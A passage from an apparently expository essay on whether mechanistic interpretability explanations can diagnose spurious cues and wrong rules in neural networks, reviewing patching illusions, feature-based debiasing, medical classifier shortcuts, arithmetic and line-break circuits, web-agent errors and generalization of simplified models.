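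A disagreement about patching shows where the pragmatic view needs more care. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one axis per number. A concept spread over many neurons may correspond to a direction in that space, so researchers can patch only the part of the activity that lies along that direction. Distributed alignment search finds such a direction by adjusting it until the patch changes the output in the intended way.

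Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can have exactly the intended effect without touching the route that the network normally uses. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x through three hidden units. The first unit holds x, but the output ignores it. The second is always 0, and the output counts it twice. The third holds x and passes it on:

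output = 0 × (first unit) + 2 × (second unit) + 1 × (third unit) = x.

For an input of 1 the units hold (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they hold (5, 0, 5). Suppose we patch from the second run into the first along a direction that weights the first and second units equally. The runs differ by 4 on the first unit and 0 on the second, and the patch splits that difference evenly, adding 2 to each. The units now hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

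That is the output for a real input of 5, but the patch has not changed the third unit, which produces the output on every real input. Instead, it took the difference between the inputs from a unit that has no effect and used it to activate a normally dormant unit. The patch therefore appears to have found where the network stores its number when it has not. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

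They found a similar pattern in GPT-2 on the John-and-Mary sentences. They looked for a direction representing which of the two names comes first and measured how much patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% would remove the preference. Patching one direction, in a layer that contributes little to the task, reduced the preference by 46.7%, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network cannot read. Patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. A direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, passed the same checks. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without the part that the relevant later components cannot read.

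In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and they show that the proposed test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the third unit is clearly the right answer. Patching it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the correct output, 5. But if a researcher removes the part of the third unit's direction that has no effect on the output and patches only the rest, the output is 1.8, so the test would classify the right answer as an illusion.

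They also question the evidence from GPT-2, because the suspicious direction reversed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find anything. A large fall in the model's preference can leave its answers unchanged if the preference was slight to begin with.

Wu and colleagues are right about the test, and by their standard 4.2% is too low for the direction to count as an explanation. But the copying network is still a problem, because the misleading patch works for every pair of inputs there. The two sides also disagree less than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the published version of the original paper. In that version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) add that the effect seems strongest when researchers fit a direction to a small dataset, and they recommend checks beyond the effect on the output.

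Méloux and colleagues suggest that the dispute goes away once each side states its goal, because a direction that supports prediction and control is useful whatever route it takes. This is their reading, and most of the reply is about geometry and experimental design. When diagnosing a wrong rule, however, prediction is possible without control, or control without prediction, as a small change to the copying network shows.

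Let the first unit hold s, the mark, and the third hold c, the lesion. The second is still always 0. The output is now always c, so the network follows the intended rule. If we patch activity from a healthy scan with the mark, (0, 1), into a healthy scan without it, (0, 0), along the same direction as before, the patch adds 0.5 to the first and second units and changes the output from 0 to 1. A researcher who saw the diagnosis switch to "pneumonia" might conclude that the network relies on the mark, but the network correctly outputs 0 for both original scans.

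In this case the patch lets the researcher control the output, and an explanation based on it can correctly predict the results of further patches. The explanation still gives the wrong diagnosis, because the patch puts the network in a state that no scan produces. The argument from shared predictions therefore covers only predictions about outputs on actual inputs, not predictions about the effects of internal interventions.

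### If researchers can test the network, why explain it?

Researchers can easily avoid the false alarm above by adding the mark to a scan and seeing what the network does. But if they have contrast inputs like this, they can measure the flip rate by running the network on them, with no explanation and no error of 2e. Without contrast inputs, though, they can't check whether the explanation's predictions for such inputs are correct. The explanation therefore seems either redundant or unverified, which is a serious objection to the whole argument.

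The framework in *Dead Salmons* gives the objection some support. Méloux and colleagues note that the question of what a network outputs on a specified set of inputs has a definite answer, whereas many questions about its internal mechanisms have more than one valid answer. If the question about outputs is the one that matters, it makes sense to test the outputs directly.

The strongest argument for using explanations is that researchers often don't know which contrast inputs to build. The small network has one possible spurious cue, and its designers already suspect it. A chest scan has many features that might go with the diagnosis, including its border, the image contrast, the patient's position and any text or equipment in the frame, and nobody can make a pair of scans for every feature and combination. If an explanation points to text in the corner, the researcher can cover the text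 and run the network again, a test that might not have occurred to anyone otherwise. Whether explanations uncover unsuspected cues in practice is an empirical question.

This reply is a large concession, because it makes the explanation a source of hypotheses and leaves the proof to the test on contrast inputs. An explanation doesn't have to be faithful to suggest a useful hypothesis. A heatmap that highlights the corner for an irrelevant reason could still lead a researcher to discover that the network depends on the mark. And a highly faithful circuit is of little use here if nobody can work out from it which feature to change.

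The reply also leaves out cases where nobody can build the contrast input. Painting a mark on a scan is easy, but changing a patient's age while keeping the rest of the image the same is much harder. Internal patching is attractive in such cases because it seems to change "age" inside the network without a new image. But a misleading patch would also do the most harm in these cases, since the researcher has no real pair of scans to check it against. The explanation may still be correct, and a close match to the network's internal steps would count in its favour, but the bound of 2e doesn't apply because nobody can measure e.

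### Why the argument doesn't extend to location and repair

Once researchers know that a rule is wrong, they usually want to know where it is in the network and how to remove it. Explanations that agree about the rule can disagree about both.

"Output s" and the double negation agree on all four inputs. But suppose an engineer sets the result of the first negation to 0. If the double negation describes the real mechanism, the network will output 1 for every input. If the network copies s directly, it has no such step to change. A repair alters the network, so its effect depends on the mechanism, which these explanations disagree about.

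Redundancy, such as the backup heads in language models, causes a similar problem. Suppose the scan classifier has two mark-readers and either is enough to produce its usual answers. A circuit containing only one of them will correctly predict that the classifier follows the mark, but an engineer who removes that mark-reader will see no change in the answers. In *Dead Salmons*, Méloux and colleagues explain that the effect of intervening on a component has a single correct value, which researchers can measure, but that this effect doesn't establish that the mechanism is located in that component.

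A successful repair is also poor evidence about location. One method of editing a language model makes a small change to the weights of a single layer, so that the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Hase and colleagues found that such edits work even in layers that apparently don't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues suggest that dormant pathways explain this. In a larger version of GPT-2, they found directions that switched the model from one fact to another when patched. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the rest of the network, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect. They then proved that for each such patch, some weight edit has the same effect on the layer's output at the patched word. An engineer can therefore change which fact a model gives by creating a new route to the output in a layer that played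 no part in recalling the original fact.

Wu and colleagues object that the researchers fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it probably wouldn't work for any others. This is a good reason not to treat the direction as an explanation of how the model recalls facts. It weakens the point about repair less, because such an edit needs to change only one fact.

Edits like these can also leave related behaviour unchanged. Makelov and colleagues cite work showing that changing one fact often fails to change others that logically depend on it. Similarly, an edit could stop the scan classifier from responding to the mark in the corner but leave it responding to the hospital's typical image border. A researcher therefore needs new contrast inputs to find out whether the edited classifier's rule is the intended one.

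## Which spurious cues and wrong rules have explanations exposed?

Explanations have exposed classifiers that relied on gender, words for religious groups or the redness of a photograph. They have also led researchers to find language models that accept a wrong sum if the same number appears twice, and a pair of symbols that makes a model miscount the characters in a line. In most of these cases, the explanation suggested which inputs to try, and the network's answers on those inputs confirmed the diagnosis.

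### Identity words in a toxicity filter

The last layer of a classifier usually computes a weighted sum of features from the layers before it. An image classifier may use 2,048 features for each class, too many for anyone to inspect. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept the earlier layers and retrained the last one with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, 20 to 30 features per class were enough for good accuracy. The sparse layer they chose to study had 72.2% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the original.

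They then checked whether people could predict the network's behaviour from these features. Annotators saw five features for an unnamed class and picked which of three images they thought the network would rate highest for it. The annotators were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original layer, compared with 33.3% by chance.

Wong and colleagues applied the method to two versions of BERT, a language model, that flag toxic comments. The first was known to wrongly treat mentions of nationalities, religions and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. Its developers had trained the second, Debiased-BERT, to correct this. For each feature in the sparse layer, the researchers made a word cloud from the words that activate it. In the first model, identity words made up 27% of the clouds for features that indicate toxicity. In Debiased-BERT, none appeared in those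 clouds, but identity words made up 43% of the clouds for features that count against toxicity.

If this is right, adding an identity word to a toxic comment should make the model classify it as harmless. The researchers appended "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly flagged. In their three printed examples, the score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, from 0.52 to 0.48 and from 0.51 to 0.45, crossing the 0.5 threshold each time. The scores moved as predicted, but all three comments started within 0.02 of the threshold, so the examples don't show how often the word would change a decision. Strictly, the diagnosis also applies only to the network with the retrained layer.

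An analyst who looked only at the five features with the largest weights in the original layer could have missed the cue. For toxic comments, those five features alone give an accuracy of 55%, against 82% for the top five in the sparse layer, so they explain little of how the classifier decides. Wong and colleagues also found the bias in the first model harder to see in the original layer.

### Gender in a classifier of professions

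In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) recreated the simplified scan example with real text. The task was to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. A balanced test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so half of its biographies were contrast inputs. The classifiers were two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, each with a final layer trained for this task.

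Their method, called SHIFT, starts from the features of sparse autoencoders. It estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's score. Removing features one at a time would take too long, so the researchers use the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as the feature's activity changes:

effect of removing a feature ≈ gradient × (0 − activity).

If a feature has an activity of 2 and the score rises by 0.3 per unit of activity (the gradient), removing the feature should lower the score by about 0.6. This estimate is too low in some early parts of the network, so the researchers average the gradient over ten points between the actual activity and zero.

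The features with large effects form the circuit, which had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. A person then looks at the passages that activate each feature most and the words it makes more likely, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant. Some promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. SHIFT sets the features judged irrelevant to zero. As an optional last step, the researchers retrain the final layer on the same biased training set.

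According to this explanation, then, the classifier relies mostly on gender, and removing these features should make its answers follow profession instead. The table gives accuracy on the balanced set. The gender columns show how often the answer matches the person's gender, so 50% means the classifier ignores gender. "Worst group" is the accuracy on the group, out of four, where it is lowest.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
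|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
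| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

Removing the chosen features almost eliminated the influence of gender, while removing the same number of random features had no effect. After retraining, both classifiers did about as well as classifiers trained on balanced data. For Gemma, removing the features without retraining damaged performance, and SHIFT then did worse than the concept bottleneck, which classifies each biography only by how closely it matches a list of concepts.

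The first row of the table is already enough to diagnose the wrong rule. SHIFT also let the researchers pick out the gender features without those labels, which they needed only to check the result.

The researchers also tried the rival explanation, a circuit of neurons, but gave up on it because they could interpret almost none of the neurons. The circuit would have given them no diagnosis, rather than a conflicting one. Even when they used the balanced labels to choose which neurons to remove, the repair was poor, and in Gemma the influence of gender rose slightly. Choosing features by their measured effect on gender accuracy gave nearly the same result on Pythia as choosing them by interpreting them. The choice between neurons and features therefore greatly affected the repair, but both classifiers had the same wrong rule whichever units the researchers used.

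A readable explanation may also leave out a lot. In a separate study of grammar, Marks and colleagues accepted a faithfulness of 0.21 to keep the circuits small enough to annotate by hand. SHIFT can work with an incomplete list of features, as long as it includes the ones that carry the cue.

### Redness and film corners in medical images

*From What to How* (2025) examines a classifier for melanoma, a skin cancer. The classifier is built on a version of CLIP, a model that links images with text. One internal component responded to red colouring and pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma", which suggests that redder images should produce fewer melanoma diagnoses.

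When the researchers altered the red colouring in the test images, the classifier's accuracy fell from 80.5% to 59.9% on melanomas and rose from 68.1% to 82.8% on other lesions. The classifier therefore changed its diagnosis for at least 20.6% of the melanomas. Any explanation that predicts the classifier's behaviour has to account for this shift.

Whether redness is a spurious cue depends on the intended rule. Some harmless growths consist of blood vessels and are red, so a doctor might also treat colour as evidence. But a change in lighting or camera settings shouldn't make the network miss a cancer, and the experiment suggests that it could.

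Explanations can also raise false suspicions. *DDxBasis* (2026) describes medical classifiers along numbered axes and flags five as possible shortcuts. These five correspond to four properties: the direction from which the X-ray was taken, the rotation of the film, how crowded an image was, and whether doctors had cut out a skin lesion or only monitored it.

The study tested reliance on each property by comparing two AUCs. The first was calculated on patients with the disease from the group where it is common and patients without it from the group where it is rare, so a classifier that uses the group as a cue will score well. The second swapped the groups, so using the same cue lowers the score. The gap between the two AUCs was 0.225 for the direction of the X-ray. For the other properties it was 0.046, 0.020 and 0.007, all below the limit of 0.05 that the researchers had set before seeing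 any results.

The study also tested film rotation, which had the gap of 0.046, by filling in the black corners that rotating a film leaves. This reduced them from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%, but the gap remained, at 0.051, which suggests that the classifier does not use the corners. The study could not test the direction of the X-ray this way, because nobody can change it while keeping the anatomy the same. The evidence for direction, the only cue the study confirmed, therefore comes from comparing different patients. Patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken from the front, and their disease may be easier to see.

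The attention head that focused on corner text may also reflect a spurious cue, but it has no proven effect. Muhumuza and Kalenzi repeated their ablation of the head in a second classifier, trained on different data to detect pneumonia, and again found no particular effect on the images where the head had focused on the corner.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

A network may also have learned a poor substitute for a whole procedure. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models, mainly Llama3-8B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They found a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.96, in which about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each later layer were enough to reproduce most of the behaviour.

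Most of these neurons follow simple patterns. One activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron raises the scores of many answers, but enough of them raise the score of 158 to make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the most important neurons into such types and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics".

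If they are right, removing the neurons for one pattern should mainly reduce accuracy on the sums that fit it. Accuracy on those sums fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and fell less on other sums. In a second test, the researchers used only the numbers in each sum to predict which neurons it depended on. Removing these neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number from patterns that didn't apply. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, so there was no sign of a backup mechanism.

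This is good evidence about the mechanism, but it does not show which sums the model will get wrong. The researchers built the circuit only from sums that the model answered correctly, as earlier circuit studies had done. They then compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to test two explanations for the errors. The first was that too few heuristics apply when the model fails, but on average more applied to the incorrect answers. The second was that the heuristics together give the right answer too little support. That support was lower when the model failed, but only slightly.

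It's also debatable whether a bag of heuristics is a wrong rule. Each heuristic is correct for the cases it covers, and enough of them together could in principle compute every sum correctly. The evidence that the model has not fully learned addition is its mistakes, which anyone can find by checking its answers. Zhou and colleagues instead hold that models add by using periodic features of numbers, which Nikankin and colleagues regard as one part of a larger mechanism. The model makes the same errors under either account, so choosing between them would not change the conclusion that it has not fully learned addition.

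### Comparing two numbers instead of checking the sum

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *The Validation Gap*, came closer to predicting a failure from a mechanism. They gave four small language models worked solutions to simple addition problems and asked whether each solution was valid. Each solution stated the sum and then repeated the result as the final answer, and they put an error in one of these two places.

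| Stated solution | Do the numbers agree? | Is it valid? | Used to find the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13 apples | no | no | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16 apples | no | no | yes |
| 5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples | yes | no | no |

On the first three rows, a model that checks the sum and one that only compares the two numbers give the same answers. The researchers found circuits that used less than 0.1% of each model's connections and had 99% to 101% faithfulness. They could not tell from that score which of the two rules the circuit computed.

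Some attention heads in the circuits attended strongly from one number to the other when their digits matched, and less when they didn't. Bertolazzi and colleagues call these "consistency heads". If the models depend on these heads, they should approve the solution in the last row, where the two numbers agree and are both wrong.

All four models struggled with solutions that contained matching errors. Each test paired a correct solution with a faulty one, and a model passed only if it accepted the first and rejected the second. Qwen-2.5-1.5B passed 12.4% of the pairs with matching errors, compared with about 60% when the error was in only one place. Yet every model completed the sums themselves with 100% accuracy. A model that judges a solution by whether its two numbers agree will approve faulty solutions when they match, but it will never reject a correct one, because two numbers that disagree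 can't both be right.

A tendency to answer "valid" when in doubt could produce the same errors, so the internal tests help identify the rule. The researchers ran Qwen on a solution with matching errors and replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity from a solution where the numbers disagreed. The model then detected the errors much more often. They also found that the correct sum could be read from the model's activity only in its higher layers, after the checking in the middle layers. Adding activity from layer 22 back into layer 1 improved detection of matching errors by around 81%. This intervention creates a state that the model never reaches on its own, so it is better evidence for a possible repair than for the rule.

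The choice of circuit probably matters little to the diagnosis. The circuits for the two kinds of error were not identical, but any explanation that predicts the answers to the last row must imply that the models accept wrong sums when the numbers match. The study covers only single-digit additions with two-digit results, in models with at most 3.8 billion parameters. Larger models may check sums differently.

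### Two symbols that upset a character count

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used an explanation to construct an input that would mislead a model. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts where to break lines in text with a fixed line width, such as an old email. The model receives text as numbered chunks, called tokens, so it has to compute how many characters they contain to detect when a line is nearly full.

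In their explanation, the model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break, compares the total with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit. One prompt has lines of up to 50 characters and stops at character 42, just before the name of a chemical element. If the element is tin, the word fits and the model writes it. If it is aluminum, the word would bring the line to 51 characters, and the model predicts a line break with probability 0.79.

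Several attention heads contribute to the count by attending from one line break to the previous one. The researchers found that in git diffs, which list changes to computer code, these heads attended from the line break to the symbols "@@" instead. These symbols separate parts of the diff, so it might make sense to start a count there. This finding suggested that "@@" would also divert the heads in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning.

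The researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminium prompt without changing the length of the line. The counting heads attended to the symbols, and the model no longer reliably predicted a line break. Because any nonsense in the middle of a sentence might disrupt a model's predictions, they also tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same positions. Most had a moderate effect and left the line break as the most likely continuation. A few were much more disruptive, and most of those looked like code or separators, such as ">>". Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more. The "@@" effect also appeared when the researchers asked the model directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

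The control makes this case convincing, although it used a single prompt and the researchers hadn't predicted the other disruptive pairs. Strictly, they exposed a narrow fault in a rule that works well on normal text.

They also described how the model stores the count in two ways, as a set of ten features that are each active over a range of positions and as a single curve along which the activity moves as the line gets longer. They treat these as descriptions of the same thing. The prediction about "@@" doesn't depend on either description, because it came from where the heads attend. An explanation that left out these heads could have predicted line breaks in ordinary text just as well, but nobody would have had a reason from it to try "@@".

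### Web agents that invent buttons

Language models that act as agents are harder to explain, because each decision depends on a long and changing context. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the actions available on the page and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% were not on the list. For example, it might try to type into a search box that the page didn't have.

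A simple program can detect this error by comparing the action with the list, so an explanation needs to show why the error happens. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that the agent often commits to a strategy, such as searching, and names the element the strategy would require.

Before the agent had written anything, a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity) could predict whether the next action would be invented, with an AUC of 0.80. Steering, which pushes the activity along a direction found by such a probe, corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, 1,000 actions would include about 96 invented ones instead of 326.

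But when the researchers changed the list from JSON, a data format, to a numbered list, the probe's predictions became much worse and steering lost much of its effect. The direction apparently reflects the format as well as the tendency to invent actions, so it isn't a general explanation of that tendency.

They also failed to find particular components responsible. The best combination of attention heads and other layer components corrected only 8.9% of invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of valid ones. Amplifying a single layer caused errors, but these were strings of meaningless characters rather than plausible requests for a search box. Most features from an existing sparse autoencoder had no clear connection with the behaviour.

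Patching showed that the list of actions influences the choice, but it did not show which property of the list matters. For half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element before and could recover it from its own history even when the researchers corrupted the list. Contrast pairs were also hard to construct, because deleting the valid action from the list made the agent invent one in only 38% of cases, and the two runs then went to different pages and could not be compared.

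The agent might instead lose track of long lists and fall back on a common action. The probe and the steering could work just as well in that case, but the remedy would be a shorter list rather than a better way of planning. Without inputs that separate the two possibilities, the study can predict and often prevent the error but cannot establish which rule produces it.

### Did the researchers already know the cue?

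Researchers who know the cue in advance may read it into ambiguous features. Their diagnosis can still be correct. The biography classifiers, for example, followed gender on the balanced set whatever researchers suspected. But knowing the cue beforehand weakens the case for using explanations to find cues, and the studies differ widely in how much their researchers knew.

In the SHIFT experiment, Marks and colleagues chose gender as the spurious cue, built the training set around it and judged the features themselves. They are right that the procedure doesn't require anyone to know the cue, but this experiment doesn't test whether it would work for someone who didn't. Automating the judge does not remove the problem. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) includes instructions for a model that judges features of chest X-rays. The instructions state that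 every training case of pneumothorax has a chest drain, and they list drains and tubes among the spurious cues. A judge with these instructions can recognise a drain feature, but that doesn't show it would have identified the problem without them.

The toxicity study started from a known bias and found that its direction had reversed, which the developers of Debiased-BERT had not intended. Nobody deliberately added the red colouring to the melanoma images, although Wong and colleagues noted in 2021 that other researchers had already found skin-lesion classifiers using irrelevant visual details. Someone must name a property, such as the direction of the X-ray, before the reliance test in *DDxBasis* can begin.

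Earlier work had shown that language models are bad at finding errors in solutions, but Bertolazzi and colleagues offered a specific reason. They had some suspicion of this reason before they measured the failure, since they included matching errors in the prompts they first used to examine the attention heads. Nikankin and colleagues already knew that their model made arithmetic mistakes, and Aghzal and colleagues knew that their web agent made mistakes. Neither of these two explanations revealed a new kind of error.

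The "@@" case is the best evidence that an explanation can point to something unexpected. Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried probing and patching without sparse features and made little progress because they did not know which quantities to look for. Still, they chose line-breaking as a task that the model does well and researchers can easily check.

Marks and colleagues also tried to remove this element of choice. They automatically grouped passages from a large body of text and computed a circuit for each of thousands of groups. One group seemed to contain a single behaviour, continuing a numbered sequence. Its circuit combined general features for "the next item" with narrower ones for finding the number that last followed the same word. The researchers had not specified this behaviour in advance, but they describe evaluating such circuits as an open problem.

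## Does an explanation that matches the network on familiar data match it elsewhere?

An explanation can agree with a network on nearly every familiar input and still disagree with it on new ones, and its mistakes can make the network look either worse or better than it is. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) showed this by turning explanations into working models and comparing them with the networks they were meant to explain.

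### Matching brackets

Their main task used strings of brackets such as "( [ ] { } )", in which each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. There were 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep in the training data. The researchers trained small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to predict the next symbol. They scored the networks' predictions of closing brackets that came at least ten positions after the matching opening bracket.

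The structure of a string is the order of its opening and closing brackets, ignoring their types. The networks made no errors on new strings with familiar structures and almost none on strings with new structures. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

The first layer appears to compute how deeply each position is nested. The second layer has one attention head, which uses the depth to find the matching bracket. For each position, the head computes a "query" and a "key", both lists of 32 numbers, and attends to the positions whose keys best fit the current query.

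To understand such a head, researchers often reduce the 32 numbers to a few that they can plot. Friedman and colleagues built this simplification into the network, keeping only the directions along which the keys and queries varied most. In a second version, they grouped similar keys and queries into clusters and replaced each with the centre of its cluster. They computed the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings, so both versions depend on data. A third version, one-hot attention, needed no data. It left the keys and queries unchanged but made the head attend only to the position with the highest score.

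With only four dimensions left, the simplified model matched the network's predictions on nearly 100% of strings with familiar structures. On new structures, its predictions differed considerably from the network's, which were still almost always right. The strongest directions carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and the simplified head tended to pick positions that were off by an even number of steps. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the network succeeded.

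The familiar test strings had at most 30 symbols, while most training strings were much longer. Friedman and colleagues also tested fresh strings drawn the same way as the training data. Nearly all of these had new structures, because so many structures are possible, and the results were almost identical to those for long strings with new structures. So the simplified model fails even on data drawn like the training data, and only the deeper nesting really departs from that data. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about unfamiliar data, but it isn't reassuring, because a near-perfect match on short strings did not extend even to ordinary long ones.

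### False alarms and missed faults

The four-dimensional explanation predicts that the network will make many errors on new structures. A researcher who had only this explanation to judge whether the network learned to match brackets might wrongly conclude that it had memorised the structures it saw in training.

One-hot attention errs in the other direction. It matched the network well on new structures but was slightly more accurate than the network on deeper nesting. In some of the network's errors, attention peaks at the right bracket but too much of it goes to other positions, which an explanation that keeps only the peak cannot show. The difference was small, so a researcher would still have learned that the network struggles with deep nesting and would have missed only part of the problem.

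One-hot attention also passed one test on new inputs and failed another. A good match on one kind of new input is therefore weak evidence of a good match on another. For this reason, the bound of 2e on a predicted flip rate holds only when researchers measure e on the contrast pairs themselves.

### Computer code

Friedman and colleagues also tested for the problem in a more practical task. They trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java functions, then simplified one attention head at a time and compared the simplified model with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. Their predictions matched more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which were not in the training data.

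The gap depended on what the model had to predict. It was small for spaces and for Java's reserved words, which the model can often guess from nearby characters. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seems to copy such names by finding where they appeared before. When the researchers reduced its keys and queries from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated names fell to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. Anyone who relied on the simplified head would underestimate how well the copying works in a new language.

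Not every shift caused a gap. Java functions with deeper nesting caused none, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps to predict a bracket. In another task, translating short instructions into commands, using a familiar verb in new combinations caused no gap, while sequences longer than those in training caused a small one.

Friedman and colleagues suggest two causes. The training data may lack the inputs that would reveal some of the directions a network uses, in which case fitting the explanation to a wider range of data should help. Alternatively, a direction may be present but weak. A method that keeps only the strongest directions would then discard it, even though the network needs it for unusual inputs, and more data would not necessarily solve this.

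These were small networks, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit might produce larger gaps, but they did not test this.

### When the network itself is unpredictable

An explanation is also unlikely to match a network on new inputs if the network behaves erratically there. The forum series that includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* describes an experiment with XOR networks, each with two hidden layers of two neurons. As in the earlier enumeration of XOR circuits, several circuits matched the network on all four standard inputs. The researchers then compared the circuits with the network on inputs they had altered, either by adding random noise or by stretching an input such as (0, 1) to (0, 10), for which the right answer is still 1.

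In Scenario A, the network had been trained on noisy inputs, so it had learned roughly where XOR's answer should change between and beyond the four standard points. The two best circuits matched the network fairly closely, and testing them on noisy or stretched inputs didn't clearly show which was better.

In Scenario B, the network was trained with almost no noise, so nothing in training determined what it should do away from the four points. The circuits diverged sharply there. One did better under noise and another on stretched inputs. On some noisy inputs, a circuit gave the right answer more often than the full network.

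The series suggests that comparing outputs is informative only to the extent that the network tracks the task. That would be a problem for diagnosis, because a researcher looking for a wrong rule is interested in the networks that do not track the task. The evidence is slight, since it comes from toy networks, and the series describes the pattern as suggestive.

The conclusion may also be too broad. Nothing made the network in Scenario B follow any particular rule away from the four points. A scan classifier that always follows the hospital's mark follows a consistent rule, though the wrong one, and a circuit could match it as closely as the circuits in Scenario A matched their network. The closeness of the match would then depend on how firmly the network's behaviour on the inputs in question is fixed, whether or not that behaviour is the intended one. The experiment cannot test this, because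 neither network had learned a consistent wrong rule.

Contrast inputs are still a hard case on either reading. In the simplified scan example, training does not directly determine the network's answers to them, so an explanation can match the network well on the training scans and still fail to reproduce those answers.

### How much error can a shift expose?

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, turns the general problem into a theorem. It compares an explanation with a reference model that has nearly the same average error on familiar data, differing by at most ε₀. It assumes that for some group of inputs the explanation's error exceeds the reference model's by at least δ on average. Suppose the data then shifts so that a share λ comes from this group and the rest comes from the familiar data as before. On the shifted data,

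explanation's error − reference model's error ≥ λδ − ε₀.

The proof takes a weighted average of the error gap on the familiar data, which is at least −ε₀, and the gap on the group, which is at least δ. Li measures errors against the "ground-truth model" that describes the data, not against a trained network. But the same argument applies to a network if we count an error whenever the explanation and the network give different answers.

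For example, suppose an explanation wrongly predicts the scan classifier's output on 1% of familiar scans but on 90% of healthy scans with the hospital's mark. At a new clinic, 30% of the scans are healthy scans with the mark, and the others resemble the familiar ones. The explanation will wrongly predict the classifier's output on at least 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.01 = 26% of the clinic's scans.

Li describes the shift needed to expose such an error as small, but whether it is depends on how much error matters, because the bound is proportional to λ. If 5% of the clinic's scans came from the group, the bound would guarantee an error of only 3.5%. The theorem also assumes that a group with a large error exists, and it doesn't provide a way to find that group or to estimate how likely such a shift is.

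The problem can be worse for diagnosis than the theorem implies. The theorem covers groups that occur in the familiar data, however rarely, so a large enough sample would contain some of them. But in the simplified scan example, the familiar data contains no contrast inputs, however large the sample.

### Does it help to use many explanations?

Li's remedy is to collect a set of explanations that perform about equally well and keep what most of them have in common. Li calls the set a "Rashomon Explanation" set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

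A language model writes each explanation as a list of plain-English rules, based on labelled examples from a data table. A second language-model agent uses the rules to make predictions, and a third revises the rules after seeing the errors. By default, Li runs this loop with 50 differently worded prompts and hides a random fifth of the table's columns at each iteration. Another module then splits the explanations into single claims, such as "high balance raises churn risk when tenure is low", and keeps those that appear in more than half of the explanations.

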